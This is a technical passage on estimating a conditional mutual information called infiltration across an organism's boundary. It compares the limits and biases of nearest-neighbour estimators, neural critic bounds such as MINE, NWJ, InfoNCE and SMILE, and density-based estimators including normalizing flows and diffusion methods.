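If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a three-dimensional cube, a smaller cube expected to hold one point spans 10,000^(−1/3), or about 5%, of each axis. In 20 dimensions it spans 10,000^(−1/20), or 63%. A point's nearest neighbour then differs from it substantially in many coordinates, and the density is unlikely to be constant between them. Reducing the span to 10% would take 10²⁰ samples.

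Estimating infiltration can easily involve more than twenty dimensions. If each of the four parts of the world has only five recorded coordinates, the joint space has 30 dimensions: ten for V′ and A′, five for E, and fifteen for V, A and P.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a rough rule for the number of samples needed. If each coordinate ranges over a width A and the finest feature of the joint density has width a, the number of samples must be much larger than A/a raised to the power of the total number of coordinates. Suppose each coordinate ranges over a width of about 1 and the leak shifts the next viscera by about 0.1, so that A/a is about 10. The number of samples must then be much larger than 10,000 with four coordinates in total (one each for V′, V, P and E), and much larger than a trillion with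 twelve. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that many traditional methods break down at around ten dimensions.

Mesner and Shalizi cite a later proof that the Kraskov estimator converges, with a bias that shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/D) up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of samples and D is the total number of coordinates. Halving this bound takes four times as many samples when D = 2, but 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many when D = 20.

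These are worst cases, and real data can be easier. Kraskov and colleagues estimated the information between one normal variable and a group of others, with all pairs equally correlated. With 50,000 samples, the estimates agreed well with theory at every dimension they tried. In such data a single shared component produces all of the dependence, so the number of recorded coordinates overstates the difficulty. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) includes the Kraskov estimator and finds that no main type of estimator is best in every case.

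### Why a leaking boundary can look closed

When V, A and P have many coordinates, the conditional estimate tends towards zero. The direction of this error matters more than its size for deciding whether a boundary leaks.

The formula shows why. The distance between two samples is the largest difference in any coordinate. If most of the coordinates belong to V, A and P, the largest difference almost always occurs in one of these. With enough of them, the k nearest neighbours in the joint space are simply the k nearest neighbours in V, A and P. All three counts then equal k, and each sample contributes

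ψ(k) + ψ(k) − ψ(k) − ψ(k) = 0,

whatever the next state and the environment have to do with each other. Mesner and Shalizi proved that their own estimator tends to zero as the dimension of Z increases, and state that the earlier estimators for mixed data do so as well.

The underestimate is large even at moderate dimensions. Suppose that every variable is a position on a circle of circumference 1, and that V, A and P have 20 coordinates in total. These coordinates and E are independent and uniform. The next viscera V′ are a copy of E plus noise spread evenly over a width of 0.05, and A′ carries no information. The infiltration is then ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, which is a severe leak. With 10,000 samples and k = 5, the cubes span about 69% of each circle, and the conditional estimate averages about 0.34 nats. A million samples would raise it to about 0.55 nats. If V, A and P had two coordinates in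 total, 10,000 samples would give a little over 2 nats.

The same effect occurs when the environment E has many coordinates. The radius then depends mainly on E and becomes so large that nearly all samples fall within it in the other variables. So m_YZ equals k, while m_Z and m_XZ both approach the sample size, and the contributions again cancel.

The conditional estimate can also be too high. If the next state and the environment both change steeply with P, then P varies enough within a single cube to make them vary together. The estimator counts this shared variation as flow, much as it would if P had not been recorded. In one of Runge's simulations, X and Y were both rapidly oscillating functions of Z plus independent noise, and only a shuffle among very few neighbours kept false alarms under control. This error matters most when V, A and P have few coordinates, because having many coordinates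 pulls the estimate back towards zero.

Leaving out a relevant coordinate of V, A or P can create the appearance of a flow where there is none, but including every coordinate that might be relevant can hide a flow that exists. A low estimate from a record with dozens of coordinates is therefore weak evidence that a boundary is closed.

Runge's test is less vulnerable than the estimate itself, because the shuffled estimates shrink towards zero along with the original one. If they shrink by similar amounts, comparing them can still reveal a leak, but the gap between them may also shrink. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) surveys six families of such tests, including the nearest-neighbour family, and discusses how power falls as the conditioning set grows. In causal discovery, where researchers use these tests to find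 out which variables influence which, missing a dependence removes a real link from the graph. When the test is applied to an agent's boundary, missing a dependence would mean failing to detect a leak.

### Strong dependence

The estimator fails when variables are very closely related, even if there are only two and both are scalar. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples the estimator needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

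Their theorem concerns d scalar variables that have a joint density, and makes no assumption about how smooth this density is. Let I be the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which for d = 2 is the ordinary mutual information. For the Kraskov estimator to come within ε nats of I, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ C exp((I − ε)/(d − 1)) + 1, with C = exp(−(k − 1)/k).

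The proof applies to a second version of the estimator, in which Kraskov and colleagues replaced the cube with a rectangle that just encloses the k neighbours. All k neighbours lie within the strip around the point in each coordinate, so each count is at least k. For two variables, the estimate therefore cannot exceed ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k, whatever the data. With k = 1 and 10,000 samples, the limit is 9.21 nats. Coming within 0.1 nats of a true value of 20 nats would take at least 439 million samples.

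The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Gao and colleagues simulated a uniform variable and a slightly noisy copy of it, the estimator needed more samples than the theorem requires, though the number grew at the same exponential rate. They attribute the failure to the estimator's assumption that density is constant across the rectangle around the neighbours. When two variables are closely related, their points lie along a thin band that fills only a small part of that rectangle.

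The ceiling is not a problem when the leak is weak compared with the noise, and Gao and colleagues note that it hardly affects telling dependence from independence. In the linear-Gaussian example, an infiltration of 10 nats would require a leak about 22,000 times as strong as the noise. The ceiling matters in continuous worlds with little or no noise. There, even a weak leak can make the true infiltration very large or infinite, but the number of samples limits how large the estimate can be.

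To correct the error, Gao and colleagues fit a second rectangle, rotated to lie along the band, to the k neighbours of each point. They then subtract the average of ln(V̄/V) from the estimate, where V is the volume of the original rectangle and V̄ that of the rotated one. This raises the estimate when the points lie along a band, because V̄ is then smaller than V. A few points scattered evenly over a rectangle can also seem to form a band by chance, so the correction applies only when V̄/V is below a threshold. Gao and colleagues set this threshold by simulation, so that V̄/V for evenly scattered points would fall below it only about once in 200 times.

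For a linear relationship between five variables with little noise, the original estimator had not converged with 100,000 samples, while the corrected one reached the true value with 100. Gao and colleagues also ranked pairs of health and economic indicators from the World Health Organization by their estimated mutual information, then hid close to 90% of the data and ranked the pairs again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7 with the correction and 0.4 without it.

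But the correction replaces the assumption of constant density with the assumption that the relationship is nearly a straight line within each neighbourhood. Convergence was much slower for a quadratic relationship between five variables, and Gao and colleagues left open whether the corrected estimator always converges to the true value. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) uses a local likelihood method to estimate the density around each point instead of assuming it is constant.

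Neither remedy carries over easily to infiltration, because both address mutual information without conditioning. The chain rule offers a way to use them:

infiltration = I(V′, A′; V, A, P, E) − I(V′, A′; V, A, P).

Estimating the two terms on the right separately and subtracting can produce an error larger than the flow. The inside of an organism changes little from one short step to the next, so both terms are large even if the flow is small. If they are 8.35 and 8.00 nats, the flow is 0.35 nats (about half a bit), while a 5% error in either term is at least 0.4 nats.

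## Neural estimators that train a critic

Nearest-neighbour estimators fail in high dimensions because hardly any sample has a close neighbour. Instead of using distances between samples, newer estimators train a critic, usually a neural network, to tell true pairs of values from randomly matched pairs. The better the critic separates the two, the more information the variables must share. A network can learn to ignore coordinates that don't matter, so researchers have been able to apply these estimators to whole images.

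### The Donsker-Varadhan bound and MINE

Write p for the true joint distribution of X and Y and q for the distribution of randomly matched pairs, so that the mutual information is D(p‖q). A critic is a function f that gives each pair (x, y) a score. For any critic whose averages are finite,

I(X;Y) ≥ E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f],

where E_p is the average over true pairs and E_q the average over random ones. This is the Donsker-Varadhan bound, named after the two mathematicians who proved it.

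The proof takes three steps:

1. Use the critic to reweight the random pairs. Let g = q e^f / Z, where Z = E_q[e^f] makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. By the definition of g, the average of ln(g/q) over true pairs is E_p[f] − ln Z, which is the right-hand side of the bound.
3. The mutual information is the average of ln(p/q) over true pairs. It exceeds the average of ln(g/q) by the average of ln(p/g), which is the KL divergence D(p‖g) and so never negative.

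The bound is therefore exact when g equals p, which happens when f is ln(p/q) plus any constant. Up to that constant, the best critic is the logarithm of how many times more often a pair occurs in the data than it would by chance.

The coin report that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). True pairs match 90% of the time and random pairs match 50% of the time. A crude critic that scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch gives 0.9 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.280 nats. The best critic scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for a match and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for a mismatch, and gives the full 0.368 nats.

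Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, used the bound as a training objective for a neural network critic. At each training step, their estimator, MINE, draws a small batch of true pairs, shuffles the Y values to make random pairs, computes the bound from the batch averages and adjusts the network to raise it. On pairs of single normal variables, MINE and the Kraskov estimator gave estimates virtually indistinguishable from the true value. With twenty-dimensional variables, MINE was clearly more accurate.

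The second term is the logarithm of an average, so its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network, is a ratio of two averages. The ratio computed from a batch is biased, especially when the batch is small. Belghazi and colleagues reduced this bias by replacing the denominator with a moving average over recent batches. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) later showed, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, that the adjusted gradients are exactly those of a different lower bound.

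The reported value is also biased. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. MINE subtracts this logarithm, so for a given critic the result is on average higher than the exact bound. Poole and colleagues point out that a Donsker-Varadhan value computed from samples is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

### NWJ and InfoNCE

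A bound published by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan in 2010, known as NWJ, avoids the logarithm:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_p[f] − E_q[e^(f−1)].

The NWJ bound follows from the Donsker-Varadhan bound because ln z is never more than z/e. Both of its terms are plain averages, so with a trained critic and fresh samples, the estimate is on average no higher than the true mutual information. But the bound is looser for most critics. The crude critic in the coin report, for example, gives 0.216 nats instead of 0.280. The best critic is 1 + ln(p/q), and adding a constant to it makes the NWJ bound worse but doesn't change the Donsker-Varadhan bound.

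InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns estimation into a matching test. It takes a batch of K true pairs and asks how well the critic can pick out the partner of each x from all K values of y in the batch. The estimate is the average over i of

ln [ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ].

This equals ln K minus the critic's average log loss in the matching test. A critic that guesses at random has a log loss of ln K, so its estimate is zero. Poole and colleagues first proved that InfoNCE is, on average, a lower bound on the mutual information. They started from NWJ and let the critic use the other samples in the batch to normalise its scores, which makes the unstable second term a constant.

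InfoNCE estimates vary little between batches, but they can require a lot of computation. A critic that processes x and y together needs K² passes to score every pairing in a batch of K samples. A separable critic passes x and y through two different networks and takes the dot product of the outputs, so it needs only 2K passes. Poole and colleagues found that separable critics made NWJ estimates more variable and generally worse, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice of critic.

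### The ceiling on InfoNCE

Log loss is never negative, so InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K, where K is the batch size. With a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, however much information the variables share and however good the critic is. An estimate of 10 nats would require a batch of about 22,000 or more, and an estimate of 20 nats would require at least 485 million.

McAllester and Stratos tested critic-based estimators on normal variables with 128 coordinates each, using batches of 128. When the true value was 106.29 nats, InfoNCE gave 4.85, MINE 34.56 and NWJ 50.46. These results overstate the estimators' accuracy, because they tuned each one's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known true value. They report that the MINE and NWJ runs were highly unstable.

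Poole and colleagues raised the ceiling by mixing InfoNCE with NWJ. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, and the ceiling becomes ln(K/α). With K = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 8.76 nats, compared with 4.16 for InfoNCE alone. Lowering α reduces the bias but increases the variance. They concluded that no method they considered had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

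### Variance that grows exponentially

The Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ bounds have no such ceiling, but their estimates become unstable. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that this happens even with a perfect critic.

Let r = p/q, the exponential of the best Donsker-Varadhan critic. Its average over random pairs is exactly 1, and both estimators have to estimate this average from samples. The variance of r over random pairs is E_q[r²] − 1. This equals E_p[r] − 1, because weighting random pairs by r turns them into true pairs. The average of r is at least the exponential of the average of ln r, and the average of ln r over true pairs is the mutual information I. So with n independent random pairs,

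variance of the estimate ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

This holds for NWJ at any sample size, and for MINE in the limit of large samples. When the mutual information is 20 nats, reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat takes at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, random pairs. Reducing it to 0.1 nats takes at least 49 billion.

For jointly normal variables, the variance of r is exactly e^(2I) − 1, which is far above the minimum. When the mutual information is 20 nats, reducing the standard deviation of this term to 1 nat takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ random pairs. N recordings can supply about N² random pairs, and with a perfect critic these are nearly as useful as independent ones. Roughly half a billion recordings would then be enough, but the critic must still score every pair. When the mutual information is half a bit, the variance of r is only 1, and 1,000 random pairs reduce the standard deviation to 0.03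 nats.

The variance is large because r is close to zero for nearly all random pairs and enormous for the few that look like true pairs. Such pairs occur with probability roughly e^(−I), so a batch much smaller than e^I usually contains none, and its average r is near 0 instead of 1. With a perfect critic, NWJ is then about 1 nat too high in most batches and far too low in a very few. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate subtracts the logarithm of this average, so it can be too high by much more.

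### Clipping the critic

Song and Ermon proposed a remedy called SMILE. It limits e^f to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ before averaging over random pairs:

SMILE estimate = E_p[f] − ln E_q[clip(e^f, e^(−τ), e^τ)].

The critic is a classifier, trained by logistic regression to estimate the probability D that a pair is a true one. With equal numbers of true and random pairs, the ideal classifier has D/(1 − D) = p/q, so f = ln(D/(1 − D)) is the score the bound requires. If the classifier were perfect, E_p[f] alone would be the mutual information. The bound's second term only corrects for errors in the overall scale of e^f, and clipping removes part of that correction to make the estimate more stable.

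Values in this range have a variance of at most a quarter of the range's squared width. For τ = 1 this limit is 1.4, so the average over n random pairs has a variance of at most 1.4/n, no matter how large the mutual information is. (Song and Ermon's published formula omits the square, apparently by mistake.) But with clipping, the estimate is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information, even with unlimited data.

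Song and Ermon compared the estimators on twenty-dimensional normal variables with batches of 64. The table gives the bias of each estimate in nats, with the variance in brackets.

| True value | InfoNCE | NWJ | SMILE, τ = 1 | SMILE, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.25 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| 4 nats | 0.99 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.22) | 0.30 (0.12) | 0.11 (0.11) |
| 6 nats | 2.31 (0.02) | 0.75 (1.36) | 0.32 (0.20) | 0.19 (0.19) |
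| 8 nats | 4.00 (0.01) | 2.30 (16.50) | 0.18 (0.28) | 0.54 (0.31) |

SMILE was less accurate when Song and Ermon cubed every coordinate of Y. Cubing doesn't change the mutual information, but when the true value was 10 nats, SMILE was off by 2.16 nats with either setting. Its good results on normal variables therefore depended partly on how easily the network could learn the right scores.

### The error in MINE's sample-size theorem

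Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that MINE does not need exponentially many samples. Their theorem concerns a network with d parameters whose scores stay between −M and M. According to the theorem, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best value the network can reach grows roughly as d ln d/ε², and no faster than the cube of M.

McAllester and Stratos found that the proof wrongly applies the Hoeffding bound for the scores to their exponentials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values from a range of width w misses the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²/w²), so the number of samples required is proportional to w². The scores f have a range of width 2M, but MINE also has to average e^f, which runs from e^(−M) to e^M.

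The mistake matters because a large estimate requires large scores. With scores between −M and M, the Donsker-Varadhan value can't exceed 2M, so an estimate of 20 nats requires M to be at least 10. When M is 10, the squared width of the range is 400 for the scores but about 485 million for their exponentials. The corrected theorem requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with M. McAllester and Stratos then proved that every distribution-free lower bound has a similar limit.

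Belghazi and colleagues also proved that MINE converges to the true value as the samples and the network grow, and this error doesn't affect that result. A later guarantee for a finite number of samples restricts the distributions instead. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (a 2022 paper on neural estimates of directed information) applies it to MINE with a single hidden layer of k neurons. For n samples of d-dimensional data, the error is at most of order

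√(d/k) + d^(3/2) (ln k)⁷/√n.

A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second. The guarantee covers only sufficiently regular distributions with bounded support, and these conditions are hard to check from recordings of an organism's environment.

### Consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information for images, so Song and Ermon tested whether the estimates follow rules that mutual information must obey. X was an image, either a handwritten digit or a small colour photograph, and Y was the top rows of the same image with the rest blacked out.

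The independence test checks that the estimate is zero when Y shows no rows and never falls as more rows appear. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE passed.

The data processing test adds a second copy of X to X, and a copy of Y with three fewer rows to Y. Neither copy adds information, so the estimate should stay the same. InfoNCE and SMILE did well, but MINE did poorly on the digits. In a further experiment that rotated the digits instead of hiding rows, MINE's estimate rose by 30% when it should not have risen.

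The additivity test estimates the information between two independent images and the top rows of each, which should be double the estimate for one image. All the critic-based estimators failed unless very few rows were visible, and with many rows, adding the second image hardly increased the estimate. The ceiling is enough to explain this for InfoNCE, since an estimate already at ln K can't double. An estimator with this fault could give about the same flow across a boundary for two large, independent leaks as for one.

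*DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on handwritten digits. Most methods did well on the first two, but SMILE's estimates varied widely without clipping. *MIST* (2025) trains a network to output mutual information directly. Its estimator approximately passed the independence test but failed the data processing and additivity tests.

### Overfitting

Most of the benchmark results above come from simulations that can generate practically unlimited data. McAllester and Stratos drew 128 new pairs at each of 3,000 training steps, or 384,000 in all, and Poole and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an infinite dataset. A recording of an organism is finite, so training must reuse the same samples many times.

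A large network can memorise the true pairs in the recording. Suppose X and Y are independent, so their mutual information is zero. If no value occurs twice, the critic can learn to score F for every true pair in the training data and 0 for every random pair. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate on the training data is then F, and further training can increase F without limit. InfoNCE would rise to its ceiling of ln K.

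Memorised pairs are no help with new data. Suppose the critic scores F for half of all new pairs and 0 for the other half, whether they are true or random. With F = 20, the estimate on held-out data, which played no part in the training, is

10 − ln(0.5e²⁰ + 0.5) = −9.3 nats,

while the estimate on the training data is 20 nats. The held-out estimate falls so far below zero because the score of a random pair enters through its exponential. A modest number of random pairs with wrongly high scores is enough to dominate the second term.

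When the variables do share information, both estimates usually rise at first, as the network learns patterns that hold throughout the data. Later the training estimate rises above the true value and the held-out estimate falls. A common precaution is to stop training at the peak of the held-out estimate. Like the maximum flow over time, this peak tends to be too high, so the final estimate should come from a third set of samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues also repeat the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to check whether it changes with sample size.

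The amount of data these estimators need depends on how much information X and Y share. Foresti and colleagues found that critic-based estimators stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the information was low and X and Y were single numbers. With 100 samples, InfoNCE had a larger average error with 128 hidden neurons than with 16 (3.16 against 2.70), as one would expect from overfitting. With 10,000 samples, the larger network was slightly better. But MINE had a smaller error with the larger network at 100 samples, so using a smaller network does not reliably reduce error when data is scarce.

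### Estimating a conditional flow

All these estimators measure ordinary mutual information, whereas infiltration is conditional on V, A and P. One could train a critic for each of the two terms in the chain rule, I(V′, A′; V, A, P, E) and I(V′, A′; V, A, P), and subtract the second estimate from the first. But the difference of two lower bounds is not a bound. It is too high if the second estimate falls further below its true value than the first does, and too low if the first falls further. To get a lower bound on the flow, one would have to subtract an upper bound on the second term. The upper bounds that Poole and colleagues describe require a known conditional distribution, which samples alone don't provide.

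Both terms can also be too large for a critic to estimate well. For the earlier values of 8.35 and 8.00 nats, InfoNCE with a batch of 128 can reach its ceiling on both terms, and their difference, the flow of 0.35 nats, is then estimated as zero. Even with a perfect critic, NWJ requires at least 420,000 random pairs to reduce the standard deviation of the first term alone to 0.1 nats.

Alternatively, the critic can compare different distributions, because infiltration is itself a KL divergence from the true distribution of all the variables to one in which E is a fresh draw given V, A and P. The analyst keeps V, A, P, V′ and A′ from each recorded moment and replaces E with another value that could have occurred with the same V, A and P. A critic given all the variables then learns to tell the original records from the altered ones. *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) uses classifiers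 to estimate conditional mutual information.

The critic now has to measure only the flow. At 0.35 nats, InfoNCE's ceiling does not limit the estimate, and the minimum variance of NWJ is only 0.42/n. The hard part is now resampling E, because in continuous data each combination of V, A and P occurs only once, so the recording contains no second value of E to draw. The analyst can borrow one from a moment with similar V, A and P, as in Runge's shuffle, or train a model to generate one. Borrowing is difficult in high dimensions because near neighbours are rare.

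Imperfect resampling has a predictable effect. If the replacement values come from a distribution r instead of the true p, an ideal critic with unlimited data gives

infiltration + average of D(p(E | V, A, P) ‖ r(E | V, A, P)).

The extra term is never negative, so poor resampling makes a boundary look leakier than it is. Suppose E is normal given V, A and P, and the model puts E's mean half a standard deviation too high. A sealed boundary then appears to leak 0.125 nats, more than a third of the half-bit leak. The errors also add up over coordinates. If E has 100 independent coordinates and the model misplaces each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the estimate shows a false flow of 0.5 nats.

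Because conditional mutual information is symmetric, the analyst can instead resample the next state (V′, A′) and leave E as recorded. This requires a decision rule, a model that predicts the next viscera and active boundary without seeing the environment. This is often easier, since the inside of an organism usually has fewer coordinates than its surroundings. The extra term becomes the decision rule's prediction error, averaged over V, A and P.

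A weak critic, by contrast, misses differences between the original and altered records, which makes the estimated flow too small. With both errors present, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the flow.

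## Estimators that model probability densities, and how the three families compare

To estimate a conditional flow with a critic, an analyst has to alter the recorded moments realistically, which is hard in high dimensions. Estimators that model probability densities avoid this step. Infiltration is how much knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the next state, so the analyst can train one predictor with knowledge of the environment and one without it, then compare their errors.

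### The difference of two log losses

McAllester and Stratos proposed this method for ordinary mutual information and called it the difference of entropies. They write mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Y), fit a model for each entropy, and use the model's average log loss as the estimate. For infiltration, the procedure becomes:

1. Train a blind predictor, which gives a probability distribution for the next viscera and active boundary (V′, A′) from V, A and P alone. This is a decision rule.
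2. Train a sighted predictor, which also receives the environment E.
3. Compute the average log loss of each on held-out records. Call these L₀ for the blind predictor and L₁ for the sighted one.
4. Take L₀ − L₁ as the estimate.

Each log loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a misfit, the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. With D₀ and D₁ for the two misfits,

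L₀ = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P) + D₀

L₁ = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) + D₁.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

L₀ − L₁ = infiltration + D₀ − D₁.

Misfit is never negative, so the blind predictor's misfit raises the estimate and the sighted predictor's misfit lowers it. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the flow, even with unlimited test data. It would be a lower bound if the blind predictor were exact and an upper bound if the sighted predictor were exact, but samples alone can't confirm that either predictor is exact.

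The errors can be large. Suppose E is a switch that moves V′ up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The true infiltration is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If both predictors use normal distributions, the sighted one fits exactly, with variance 0.01. The blind one fits a single bell curve, with variance 1.01, to two separate peaks, so the estimate is ½ ln(1.01/0.01) = 2.31 nats. Suppose instead that V′ moves up when two switches in the environment match and down when they don't. A sighted predictor that adds up the effects of the two switches predicts no better than the blind one, so the estimate is zero.

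The regression estimator in the linear-Gaussian example is a special case, with normal predictors and log losses computed on the training data. With 1,000 samples and 500 irrelevant coordinates in E, it estimated half a bit of flow across a sealed boundary. On new data, the same two regressions would give about −1.2 nats, because the regression that includes E has fitted 500 coefficients to chance patterns and its squared errors are about four times as large as it predicts. True flow is never negative, so the estimate on new data can be recognized as wrong, while the one on training data looks plausible.

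Log loss has one great advantage over the critics' bounds: it is a plain average, with no exponential in it. McAllester and Stratos show that if a model's log loss always lies between 0 and F, its average over N fresh samples is within

F √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For F = 100 nats, about 26,500 samples are enough to measure the average loss to within 1 nat with 99% confidence. To reduce the standard deviation of an NWJ estimate to 1 nat when the mutual information is 100 nats would take at least 10⁴³ random pairs. However, the formula covers only the log loss of a given model. It puts no limit on the misfits.

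### The 2020 experiment

McAllester and Stratos compared their method, the difference of entropies, with other estimators on 128-coordinate normal variables. When the true mutual information was 106.29 nats, InfoNCE, which they call contrastive predictive coding, gave 4.85, and their method gave 104.18, again with settings tuned against the known answer. When the true value was 18.41 nats, their method gave 18.38 and MINE gave 9.38. Replacing the normal models with logistic ones, which have the wrong shape for these data, hardly changed the results, presumably because the errors in the two entropy estimates nearly cancelled.

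This test favoured the method because the data were jointly normal, so a simple model could fit them almost exactly. *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) later tested the difference of entropies on more varied distributions. With normal models, the method's estimates reached 7.9 nats, although no true value exceeded 1.7.

McAllester and Stratos also applied the method to text. They trained one model to predict a news article or a sentence by itself, and another to predict it given a related article or a translation. The training data were 68,348 article pairs and 160,239 English-German sentence pairs. As a control, they repeated the estimates on randomly shuffled pairs.

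| Pairs | Estimate, bits |
|---|---|
| Related articles | 120.34 |
| Shuffled articles | −2.38 |
| Translations | 54.72 |
| Shuffled translations | −2.64 |

The true values for the real pairs are unknown. The shuffled pairs should share almost no information, so their estimates suggest an error of two or three bits, at least when the true value is near zero. That error is small compared with 120 bits, but it would hide a leak of half a bit.

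### Normalizing flows

The example of the switch shows that a normal distribution can be too crude for a predictor. A normalizing flow is a more flexible model of density (the word "flow" here has nothing to do with infiltration). It is a neural network f that transforms the data reversibly, trained so that the transformed data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density at a point x is the simple density n at f(x), multiplied by the factor by which f stretches volumes near x:

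ln q(x) = ln n(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. If the network also receives V, A and P, or these and E, it can serve as the blind or the sighted predictor.

Separately trained density models usually contradict each other. A model of the pair (X, Y) implies some distribution for X, and this is generally not the one that a separate model of X gives. According to Foresti and colleagues, this mismatch can introduce a large bias. They describe a remedy that Butakov and colleagues published in 2024, which relies on the fact that reversible transformations of X and Y leave their mutual information unchanged. One normalizing flow turns X into a normal variable ξ and another turns Y into a normal variable η. A simple model then describes how ξ and η depend on each other. If this model is jointly normal, the mutual information is

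½ ln(det Σ_ξ · det Σ_η / det Σ_ξη),

where the Σs are the covariance matrices of ξ, of η and of the two together.

If the simple model's joint and marginal distributions are consistent, the error is at most the KL divergence from the true distribution of (ξ, η) to the model. The error can still be large. Suppose X is normal and a coin flip decides whether Y is X or −X. Both variables are already normal and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero, but the true mutual information is infinite. Foresti and colleagues say that such methods do well on high-dimensional tests with high mutual information, but that having to choose a simple family for the dependence limits their use on real data.

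### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove normal noise that has been added to data. The variance t of the noise grows steadily from zero. At each noise level, the score is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density, and it points from a noisy value towards more probable ones. A network trained to remove the noise learns the score as a by-product.

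Franzese and colleagues use scores to calculate KL divergence. If p and q are two distributions with scores s_p and s_q, and the noise grows to a final level T, then

D(p‖q) = ½ ∫₀ᵀ E_p[‖s_p − s_q‖²] dt + D(p_T‖q_T).

The last term is the divergence that remains between the two distributions after the noise is added. It goes to zero as T grows, and their estimator, MINDE, leaves it out.

For infiltration, p is the distribution of the next state given V, A, P and E, and q is its distribution given only V, A and P. The estimate therefore compares a denoiser that is given E with one that is not. MINDE's conditional version, MINDE-C, uses one network for both scores and blanks out the conditioning variable to get the unconditional score. Here the analyst would blank out only E, so they would not need to resample anything.

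The linear-Gaussian example confirms the formula. V′ has variance 0.01 for someone who knows everything and 0.02 for someone who doesn't know E. At noise level t, the average squared difference between the scores is

1/(0.01 + t) − 1/(0.02 + t).

Half the integral of this from zero to infinity is ½ ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.347 nats, the same half bit as before.

Learned scores contain errors. If e₁ is the error of the sighted score s₁ and e₀ that of the blind score s₀, the estimate is off by

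½ ∫₀ᵀ E[‖e₁ − e₀‖² + 2(s₁ − s₀)·(e₁ − e₀)] dt.

Errors common to both scores cancel. The second term can have either sign, so MINDE gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Franzese and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the limits that McAllester and Stratos proved apply to guaranteed lower bounds, but MINDE avoids those limits only because it doesn't guarantee a bound.

If the boundary is sealed, s₁ equals s₀ and only the squared term remains. Errors in the scores can then only make the boundary look leaky, whereas the difference of log losses can also be negative.

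Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, replace the added noise with random paths from X to Y. The procedure is:

1. For each recorded pair, draw a path of Brownian motion that starts at x₀ (the value of X) at time 0 and ends at x₁ (the value of Y) at time 1.
2. Train a network to predict the drift, (x₁ − x_t)/(1 − t), from the starting point x₀, the time t and the current position x_t. This is the velocity that would bring the path to its end on time.
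3. Do the same for shuffled pairs.
4. Estimate the mutual information from the difference between the two drifts:

I(X;Y) = (1/2ε) ∫₀¹ E[‖v_true − v_shuffled‖²] dt,

where ε is the variance of the Brownian motion per unit of time and the average is over true pairs. If X carries information about Y, the starting point helps to predict where a true path will end. The formula has no leftover term like MINDE's, because true and shuffled paths start from the same distribution. Kholkin and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this holds only if the network learns the drifts exactly. For infiltration, the shuffled pairs would have to keep their dependence on V, A and P, which brings back the resampling problem of the critics.

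### Tests with a known answer

Researchers mostly tested estimators on normal variables until *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 40 tasks. It includes long-tailed distributions, variables bent into spirals by reversible transformations, and sparse interactions, in which only a few of many coordinates depend on each other. Sparse interactions are the most relevant to leaks, since most of an organism's environment has no direct effect on its inside. The Kraskov estimator performed considerably worse on sparse interactions than on dense ones, and even neural estimators failed to capture the information in ten interacting pairs of variables.

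The same group's *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) summarises the recommendations, which are to use the Kraskov estimator in low dimensions, neural estimators in high dimensions if only a few coordinates interact, and a method based on linear correlations for jointly normal variables. Estimates can differ widely even on a normal distribution. For a sparse normal distribution with 25 coordinates and a true value of 1.02 nats, six estimators given 5,000 samples produced average estimates from 0.18 to 1.08 nats.

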